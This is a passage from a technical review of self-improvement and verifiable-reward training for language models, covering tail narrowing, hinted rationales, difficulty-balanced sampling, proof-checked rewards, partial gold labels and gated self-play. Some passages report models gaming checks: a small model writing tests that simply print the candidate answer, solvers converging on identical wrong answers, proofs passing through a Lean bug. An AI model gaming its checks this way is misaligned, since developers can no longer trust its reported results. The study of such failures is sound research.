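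In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) studied four open models that trained for several rounds on their own accepted solutions to mathematics problems. Compared with the original training data, these solutions covered fewer hard problems, were shorter and used more predictable wording. Ding and colleagues call this loss of rare cases tail narrowing. Most of the improvement came in the first round, and progress stopped after the third. With only one or two attempts per problem, three of the models did worse than after ordinary fine-tuning on the original data.

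A modest bias towards typical cases in each round of sampling can almost eliminate rare ones. If the cases follow a bell curve, this bias multiplies the variance by a factor λ each round. When λ is 0.9 in every round, the variance falls to 35% of its original value after ten rounds. The share of cases more than three of the original standard deviations from the average then falls from about one in 370 to less than one in two million.

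### The same gap in reinforcement learning

GRPO reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it, because a problem still produces no update if every attempt fails. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, every attempt fails in 92% of groups of eight and 53% of groups of 64.

GRPO is better than fine-tuning on accepted solutions in two ways. It stops updating on a problem once every attempt succeeds, and it gives rare successes more weight. One correct solution among eight receives an advantage of √7, or about 2.65. In groups of eight, the factor that scales the update is on average about 18 times as large for a problem with a 50% success rate as for one with a 1% rate. With fine-tuning, the first problem contributes 50 times as many accepted solutions as the second.

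### Showing the model the answer

Zelikman and colleagues tried to recover the missing problems with a second attempt, which they call rationalization:

1. The model receives a problem it got wrong, with the correct answer marked.
2. It writes reasoning that leads to that answer.
3. The filter keeps the reasoning if it ends in the correct answer.
4. The researchers remove the hint, so the training example looks as if the model had solved the problem unaided.

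With rationalization, the share of problems in the final training data rose from 69.7% to 86.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 25.0% to 28.7% on GSM8K. Hinted solutions account for only part of the increase. On CommonsenseQA they covered 8.5% of the problems, and the model solved another 78.2% without a hint. On GSM8K they covered 0.5%. The GSM8K run with hints also had ten more rounds, which may explain much of the increase there. Accuracy on GSM8K was 10.7% with rationalization and 10.1% without it.

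Hints helped more on addition problems. With them, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from below 1% to 32% after one round, and the model could learn to add numbers of several lengths at once.

The hint, which is the correct answer y, changes the distribution of the model's rationales r for problem x from p(r | x) to p(r | x, y). Estimating the original policy gradient from hinted samples would require weighting each one by the ratio of its probability without the hint to its probability with it. STaR gives them all full weight. A solution that the model would almost never have found without the hint can therefore affect training as much as a typical one, but so can a justification that the model made up to fit the answer.

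The answer check does little to filter out such justifications, because the model can copy the answer from the hint. Zelikman and colleagues give an example from a run that included some hints in training. The question was where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France, and the dataset's answer was a train station. The model's output said that people can wait for flights at an airport, then concluded that the answer was a train station.

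### Making more attempts at hard problems

Another remedy is to keep sampling until the hard problems have enough correct solutions. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) began by measuring the imbalance in MetaMathQA, a widely used dataset whose developers had sampled every problem equally often. The dataset had no new solutions for 51.1% of the hardest problems in the MATH training set. The hardest of the five difficulty levels was the largest in MATH but supplied only 10.5% of the generated solutions.

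Tong and colleagues tested two alternatives to equal sampling. The first, Uniform, sets a target of 40 correct solutions for every problem. The second, Prop2Diff, sets higher targets for problems where attempts fail more often, up to 192 solutions for the hardest. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training on about 590,000 examples from each method.

| Model | Equal sampling | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
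|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The two stronger models gained only about one point. Tong and colleagues suspect that these models had already learned most of what they could from the problems. On GSM8K, where most problems are easy, Prop2Diff was slightly worse than equal sampling for all four models. Adding just one solution for each missing hard problem also made little difference on MATH, so hard problems seem to need many examples.

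Those examples take a lot of computation to produce. At a success rate of 1%, 40 correct solutions take about 4,000 attempts, compared with about 44 at a rate of 90%. Tong and colleagues made about 150 million attempts in total. A single model, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, generated all the solutions, and the other models trained on them once. The experiment therefore shows the value of balanced data but doesn't test a self-improvement loop.

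If the verifier is imperfect, balancing also raises the share of wrong solutions in the training data, because more of the data then comes from hard problems. For example, the filter described earlier accepts 5% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones. If it is applied to two problems with success rates of 50% and 1%, 14% of the accepted solutions are wrong when both problems get the same number of attempts, rising to 45% when both contribute the same number of accepted solutions.

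### Giving the model part of a solution

Ding and colleagues compared extra attempts with several kinds of hint on problems the model solved less than half the time. In the method that worked best, the model received the first steps of a reference solution after failed attempts and had to complete it. The table shows results for Llama3-8B. Coverage is the share of training problems with at least one correct solution, and accuracy is the average on test problems from the three datasets used in training.

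| Method | Total attempts | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 attempts per problem | 240,000 | 68.6% | 36.9% |
| Up to 128 further attempts at hard problems | 1,260,000 | 88.7% | 37.6% |
| Correct answer as a hint | 310,000 | 98.5% | 38.7% |
| Partial solution as a hint | 320,000 | 90.2% | 41.6% |

Coverage was highest when the model saw the correct answer, but accuracy was higher when it saw a partial solution. The same was true of the other three models. This is probably because the first steps lead the model towards a valid method, whereas with only the answer it has to invent one. Too much help can also be harmful, since the model skipped steps in its own solution more often when it saw the full reference solution.

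But the developer then needs worked solutions to the hard problems, which is the expense that a self-improvement loop is meant to avoid.

### Keeping the solutions varied

Filtering can also reduce the variety of solutions to problems that remain in the training data. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STaR*, trained Mistral-7B on MATH for nine rounds and found that its correct solutions became much more alike. They then designed a method that adjusts the sampling temperature and the strictness of the filter in each round. It chooses the settings with the highest average balance score, which for one problem is

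balance score = min(n′/n*, 1) · n′/n

where n is the number of accepted solutions, n′ is how many of them are correct and different from one another, and n* is the number the developer wants. Suppose n* is 8. Accepting only two solutions, both correct, scores 0.25. Accepting 64 solutions of which 16 are correct and distinct also scores 0.25, while accepting ten of which eight are correct and distinct scores 0.8. The method raised the temperature from 0.5 in the first round to about 1.1 in later ones, which kept the samples varied as the model became more confident.

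| Training method | Pass@1 on MATH | Pass@32 on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the original solutions | 17.0% | 60.8% |
| Loop with an answer check | 23.0% | 57.2% |
| Loop with an answer check and a reward model | 23.2% | 62.6% |
| B-STaR, with the same two filters | 27.8% | 67.2% |

With only an answer check, the loop made the model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt but less likely to find a correct solution in 32 attempts. Adding a reward model that scored each step prevented this second effect, and adjusting the settings further improved both measures.

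Pass@32 doesn't fall in every loop. Zeng and colleagues tested another fine-tuning loop with the same answer check, and it reached a pass@32 of 63.4%. The method that had lowered pass@32 in mathematics raised it from 43.5% to 45.8% on programming problems, where tests were the only filter.

### Generating hard problems with a verifier

All these methods work with a fixed set of problems. A model can also write new ones, but if it earns a reward whenever a solver fails, it can simply write problems that have no solution. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, prevent this with a verifier. Their method, VHG, trains a setter to write a problem x together with its solution y*, and gives it the reward

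R = V(x, y*) · (1 − solver accuracy)

where V is 1 if the verifier accepts the pair and 0 otherwise. A valid problem that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, while an invalid problem earns nothing.

Integrals suit this method because they are often hard to find but easy to check. One generated problem is to integrate (eˣ(2x + 1) − 1)/(2√x). The answer, √x(eˣ − 1), is hard to guess, but a computer algebra program can differentiate it and confirm that the result matches the original expression.

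Lai and colleagues compared VHG with R-Zero, in which one model writes problems and another labels them by majority vote. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) points out that these labels become less reliable as the problems get harder. R-Zero also cannot keep a problem if no solver attempt supports its label. In VHG, valid problems that the solver never solved made up 4.6% of the candidates in the first round and 8.7% in the third.

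The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base on the competition problems in AntiderivBench, a test of integration.

| Training method | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 57.0% |
| GRPO | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| GRPO with added fine-tuning data | 42.9% | 63.5% |
| R-Zero, three rounds | 30.5% | 55.5% |
| VHG, three rounds | 51.0% | 71.4% |

VHG also raised average accuracy in general mathematics from 56.8% to 69.0%. The verifier there was a language model, so it may have accepted some invalid problems.

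The reward is highest for problems that the solver never solves, which give GRPO nothing to learn from until the solver has practised enough on other problems to succeed occasionally. R-Zero avoids this by favouring questions on which about half the solver's answers match the majority label, but the harm from its unreliable labels seems to have outweighed the benefit of better-chosen difficulty.

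### Losing track of what the model can't solve

Because STaR discards failed attempts, the model never sees an example of its own work marked as wrong. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, argue that this makes models overconfident. They measured calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. After each solution, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" as its confidence. They then grouped the answers by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

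ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

EPICAR keeps the ordinary training on correct solutions, but also uses the failed ones. It trains the model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether each solution, correct or failed, is right. The table shows calibration error on MATH after three rounds, where lower is better. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are right, that group's error is 0.30 before weighting.

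| Model | Before training | STaR | EPICAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

These results give only limited support to the claim that STaR damages calibration. Calibration error rose sharply for one model and slightly for two, and fell slightly for the other three. Even in Qwen-3-4B, where the error nearly tripled, the model's confidence became a better guide to which answers were right.

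EPICAR had a lower error than STaR on all but the two smallest of the six models. On three of the six, its error was higher than with no training. The extra labels come from the same answer check, so using failures this way needs no new outside information, but it seems to require a model that can judge its own work.

### Whether RLVR teaches a model anything new

Training that mostly reinforces solutions to problems the model can already solve may make the model more reliable without extending what it can do. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 50% to 99% but lowers it on another from 1% to 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 49.5%, but average pass@100 falls from 82% to 50%.

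In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern for RLVR. The trained models did better than the starting models with few attempts at each problem, but worse with many. They concluded that the RLVR methods of the time mainly made models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce. *DeepSeekMath* had suggested something similar a year earlier.

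One reply is that the training runs were too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on several kinds of reasoning task. They reported gains in pass@k, including on some tasks where the starting model had failed at every attempt.

A second reply is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. If the possible answers are the whole numbers from 0 to 999, as on AIME, a model that guesses at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Real models guess better than that, so a high pass@k for the starting model may not show that it can solve the problem. This is a reason to use CoT-Pass@K, which also requires sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues found that the RLVR-trained model scored higher than the starting model on that measure.

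Pass@k can also make a rare ability look new. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has about a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. If it does, and then solves the problem regularly after training, the ability will seem new, although training has only made a rare solution common. This is still a large practical improvement, because few users would make 1,000 attempts or know which one to trust.

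More recent results suggest that narrowing depends on how developers train the model. Zhu and colleagues raised pass@k by penalising wrong outputs without rewarding correct ones. In the integration experiment, ordinary GRPO raised pass@8 by about 4 points, while VHG, which supplies harder verified problems, raised it by about 14. Eight attempts are too few to test Yue and colleagues' claim about large k, but integrals would suit a larger test because a program can check each answer exactly and a model is unlikely to guess one by chance.

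## How much outside checking is enough

Developers who can't check every output can combine internal signals with a limited outside check. That check has to cover the cases where the model's samples are most likely to agree on a wrong answer. Methods with no outside signal can be made more cautious, for example by withholding positive rewards unless the vote is concentrated, as in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), but they still can't detect a wrong answer that most samples share.

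### Proving only the winning answer

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, let the model's samples propose an answer and use a formal proof to decide whether it earns a reward:

1. The model writes eight solutions, and the most common final answer becomes the candidate.
2. An automatic pipeline translates the problem and the candidate into a formal statement for the proof checker Lean.
3. The pipeline searches for a proof, and Lean checks it.
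4. If Lean accepts the proof, solutions with the candidate answer earn 1 and all others earn 0. Otherwise, a fallback rule sets the rewards.

This takes one verification per group of eight, no matter how many different answers the group contains. But a candidate without a proof may still be correct, because the translation or the proof search may have failed.

The fallback gives no positive reward to the unproved majority answer. It ranks the remaining solutions by how well they agree with one another. If α is the majority's share of the solutions, the rewards are

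majority answer: −cα + cα²

any other answer: α(zᵢ − z̄) + cα²

where zᵢ is the share of the other minority solutions that agree with solution i, z̄ is the average of these shares, and c is 0.01.

If Lean finds no proof for the majority answer, 5, in the apple problem, then after GRPO's normalisation the three correct solutions get an advantage of about +0.84, the four that answer 5 get −0.02, and the one that answers 6 gets −2.42. With ordinary majority labels, the correct solutions would have got an advantage of −1.

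The fallback does harm if the majority answer was right. If five solutions answer 4, two answer 5 and one answers 6, a failed proof search gives the two solutions that answer 5 an advantage of about +1.20. If all eight agree and the search finds no proof, the rewards are identical, so the model is not updated.

Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 problems from MATH. The table shows average scores over nine benchmarks, five in mathematics and four covering programming, instruction following and general knowledge.

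| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Majority labels | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| JURY-RL | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Proof, or no reward if none is found | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Proof, or the majority label if none is found | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |

JURY-RL matched gold rewards on these averages. The averages for Qwen2.5-7B were identical, but the scores on individual benchmarks differed. JURY-RL scored lower on AIME 2024 (13.8% against 18.3%) and AIME 2025 (7.5% against 11.3%), and made up the difference mainly on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

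The last row is puzzling. If the majority answer earns the reward with or without a proof, the rule is the same as training on majority labels, yet two of the models scored 4 and 7 points lower. Either the implementations differed or separate training runs vary widely. If runs vary that much, the smaller gaps in the table are uncertain too.

### When the formal statement doesn't match the problem

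On the training problems, 15.5% of the answers the JURY-RL pipeline accepted were wrong (a precision of 84.5%), compared with 24.1% for a language model acting as judge. But the pipeline rejected 12% of correct answers, while the judge rejected 4%. Chen and colleagues attribute the pipeline's errors to the steps before the proof check, such as translation.

Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, so a valid proof of a mistranslated problem can earn a reward for a wrong answer. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) is the audit with 4,833 findings that Gupta and Joshi cite. It ran automatic checks on about 10,000 statements in 13 versions of five published benchmarks. For 398 findings, it had machine-checked evidence of a defect, such as a counterexample. Many of the others are warnings that may be false alarms, and the versions overlap,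 so the counts don't give an error rate.

The defects they describe would affect a reward in different ways:

- **An easier statement.** One problem asks for a proof of an inequality and the cases in which equality holds, but the formal version leaves out the second part. A solution could be wrong about those cases and still pass.
- **Contradictory assumptions.** Anything follows from a contradiction, so a proof exists for any answer. In JURY-RL, the check would then approve whichever answer won the vote.
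- **Different arithmetic.** In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A statement that looks right can therefore mean something else.

Mistranslation can also make a correct answer impossible to prove, which would trigger the fallback.

The software around the proof checker can also fail. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success even though the theorem had not been properly checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on the bug.

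The audit didn't examine the statements that JURY-RL generates during training. It shows how a proof-based reward can go wrong, but the 84.5% precision is a better indication of how often JURY-RL's reward did.

### Buying gold answers for a fifth of the problems

A developer could instead pay for gold answers to some of the problems. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found that the choice of problems matters. They measure the value of a gold answer by how much it would change the update:

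gap = √( Σ (Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)² )

where Aᵢ is the advantage of solution i under the gold answer and Ãᵢ its advantage under the majority label. If the majority label is right, the gap is zero and a gold answer adds nothing. In the apple problem the gap is 5.33, close to the maximum of 5.66 for eight solutions, because the correct answer is present but outvoted. If the majority label is wrong and no solution is correct, the gap is only 2.83. A gold answer would then cancel a harmful update, but it would give the model nothing to learn from.

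Computing the gap requires the gold answer, so the method, CARE, predicts it with two small classifiers. Their inputs include how the votes are split, the lengths of the solutions and the model's internal activations. In each batch:

1. The first classifier estimates how likely each majority label is to be right. The most reliable 10% to 25% of problems keep their majority labels, with weaker updates when the estimate is lower.
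2. For the rest, the second classifier predicts how many correct solutions the majority outvoted, which determines the expected gap.
3. The developer buys gold answers for the problems with the largest expected gaps, up to 20% of the batch.
4. Training ignores the remaining problems.

The new gold answers also train the classifiers. Wang and colleagues trained four models for two passes through DAPO-17k, which required about 3,500 gold answers per pass. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. In the "ideal choice" column, they selected the 20% using the true gaps, which a developer wouldn't know, and kept majority labels for all other problems.

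| Model | Majority labels only | 20% gold, random | 20% gold, ideal choice | CARE | All gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.2% | 22.9% | 22.8% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.0% | 32.2% | 35.0% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.5% | 35.5% | 39.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 26.3% | 26.2% | 27.6% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

Adding gold answers at random didn't prevent collapse or improve the scores, because most of the wrong majority labels stayed in the data. CARE trained stably and closed between 55% and 100% of the gap to training with full gold labels.

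Targeting the gold answers explains only part of this result. Choosing the problems ideally beat choosing them at random by 1 to 4 points on three models, but not on the smallest. CARE gained another 2 to 4 points, even though it could only predict the gaps. It probably did so because it dropped most of the problems with doubtful labels. Two further experiments support this explanation. Training stayed stable when Wang and colleagues removed only the problems with wrong majority labels, and training on the random 20% alone worked better than adding majority labels for the other 80%.

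The classifiers take little compute to run. On the 4-billion-parameter model, CARE took about 8% longer to train than a run on randomly chosen gold answers. Using more gold answers also helped. On the smallest model, CARE with 40% of the gold answers matched training on all of them.

### Giving checked solutions extra votes

T³RL, the tool-weighted voting method of Liao and colleagues, checks every solution, but the check is often wrong. Only 25% of the Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solutions that passed were correct, and the figures for two other models were 39% and 38%.

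Such a check can still be informative if correct solutions are rare. It passed 51.5% of the correct solutions and gave the right verdict on 73.2% of all solutions, which implies that about 13% of the solutions were correct. Passing the check raised a solution's chance of being correct from 13% to 25%, and failing lowered it to about 9%. A pass multiplied the odds of being correct by about 2.2, and by about 2.5 for the other two models.

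A hard filter discards the solutions that fail the check, which here included almost half of the correct ones. Suppose eight solutions reach the correct answer and one of them passes, while three share a wrong answer and two of those pass. A hard filter counts only the passes, so the wrong answer wins 2 to 1. If each pass counts as five votes and each failure as one, the correct answer wins 12 to 11. This soft weighting favors solutions that pass but still counts the agreement among those that fail.

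This would explain why extra votes worked better than a hard filter in the experiments. The exact weight made little difference, since counting a pass as two votes gave results within 0.4 points of counting it as five.

The model that writes the checking programs doesn't need to be able to solve the problems. The one used for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored only 1.7% on AIME 2024, yet its checks produced T³RL's five-point gain there. That test has only 30 problems, so the gain is one and a half problems. Running a program adds outside evidence even if the model being trained wrote it. All three models that Liao and colleagues tested with self-written checking programs still improved, by between 0.9 and 3.6 points.

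The checking model must be able to write a real test. A model with half a billion parameters often copied the solution's answer into a command that printed it, so the output matched whether or not the answer was correct. Average accuracy in that experiment was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% with ordinary majority-vote labels.

A useful check can also save more compute than it uses by reducing the number of samples needed. On AIME 2024, tool-weighted voting over 16 solutions per problem reached 20.0%, compared with 15.8% for majority voting over 64 solutions, and used 60% fewer tokens.

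### Checking problems that the model writes itself

When a model also writes its own training problems, it can produce ones that have no definite answer. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes Absolute Zero, a 2025 method that starts from one base model and uses no human-written tasks. The model acts as a proposer, which writes a short program and an input, and as a solver, which predicts the output. Running the program gives the correct answer.

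Execution can therefore check both the problem and the solver's answer. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested the two uses separately with Qwen3-4B-Base. Its gate admits a program to the training data only if the program runs and gives the same output twice. The solver's reward depends on either the true output or the share of its 16 answers that agree. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails, and failure is measured against either the true output or the output the proposer claimed.

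They ran each combination on Python programs and on a small artificial language in which every valid program has exactly one whole-number output.

| Gate | Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
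| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claim | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

With the gate on, training was stable under every reward, even agreement, which uses no true outputs. Every Python run without the gate collapsed. When the solver was rewarded for agreement, it learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Rewarding it for matching the true output filled the training data with programs whose output no prediction could reliably match, because it could change between runs. The output might depend, for example, on Python's random ordering of certain data.

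The claim that no reward is sufficient without the gate holds only for Python. In the artificial language, the runs rewarded by true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy, because the language rules out ambiguous programs. The survey's summary, that collapse is the default when either the gate or the grounding of rewards fails, is also too strong, because two gated runs that rewarded the solver for agreement alone remained stable.

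None of these runs lasted more than 700 steps, so they might have collapsed with more training. The most stable run with majority rewards by He and colleagues did not collapse until around 1,000 steps.

Pu and colleagues then let a share of the faulty programs through the gate and rewarded the solver for agreeing with the proposer's own claims about them. Python accuracy was 67% when no faulty programs got through, 65% when 20% of them did, and 0.4% when 40% did. At 40%, the gate still admitted every valid program and rejected 60% of the faulty ones, so Youden's index was 0.6, well above the theoretical threshold of zero for a fixed set of problems. In self-play, admitted programs also influence what the proposer writes next, so the faults can multiply.

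The collapse did not show in the average over several benchmarks. At the 40% leak, that average was 33%, slightly above its starting value, while accuracy on the training task was near zero.

Even a small leak may not be safe. A 5% leak from the start hardly affected accuracy, but when Pu and colleagues introduced the same leak after 150 strict steps, accuracy at step 500 was 48%, compared with 69% without a leak. It's unclear why the later leak did more harm, and the difference may be due to a single bad run.

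The strict gate kept training stable, but the model stopped improving after about 440 steps. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the data. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside problems instead of loosening the gate.

### How true outputs can speed up collapse

Without the gate, a solver trained on agreement collapsed sooner on Python when the proposer's reward used true outputs than when it used the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that true outputs lead the proposer to write clean, well-structured programs. In their account, the solver's answers converge fastest on such programs, whether or not those answers are right.

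The proposer's reward may make the problem worse. It equals one minus the solver's accuracy, so both roles earn the maximum reward when the solver's answers for a program all agree but are wrong. The true outputs then help the proposer find the programs that mislead the solver most.

The evidence for the paradox is limited. Both Python runs ended near zero and differed only in how fast they got there. In the artificial language, the run with true outputs ended at 38% and the run without them at 18%, so the true outputs seem to have reduced the damage there.

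### What to do with unconfirmed outputs

| Method | What the outside check covers | What happens to the rest | Largest model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| JURY-RL | The winning answer for each problem | An unproved winner gets no positive reward | 7 billion parameters |
| CARE | 20% of problems | Most are dropped | 8 billion |
| Tool-weighted voting | Every solution, with many errors | Failed solutions keep one vote | 4 billion |
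| Gated self-play | Every self-written program | Faulty programs are excluded | 4 billion |

In all four methods, how unconfirmed outputs were handled mattered as much as the check itself. CARE's random gold answers failed because the rest of the data was unchecked majority labels, and self-play failed when faulty programs entered it. Discarding outputs that fail a check works well if the check rejects few good ones, as is probably true of the gate on programs. The tool check rejected about half of the correct solutions, so it worked better as a weight than as a filter.

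The amount of checking needed varies from loop to loop. A fifth of the gold answers was nearly enough for some of Wang and colleagues' models, but stopping the "python" exploit required an exact check on every second step. The amount probably depends on whether the unchecked errors are scattered or share a pattern that training can reinforce.

The experiments cover mathematics, logic puzzles and short programs, where a proof, a known answer or running the code can show whether an output is right. Wang and colleagues leave code generation, tool use and tasks with images to future work. None of the four methods has been tested on open-ended writing or long software projects, where a reliable outside check is harder to build.
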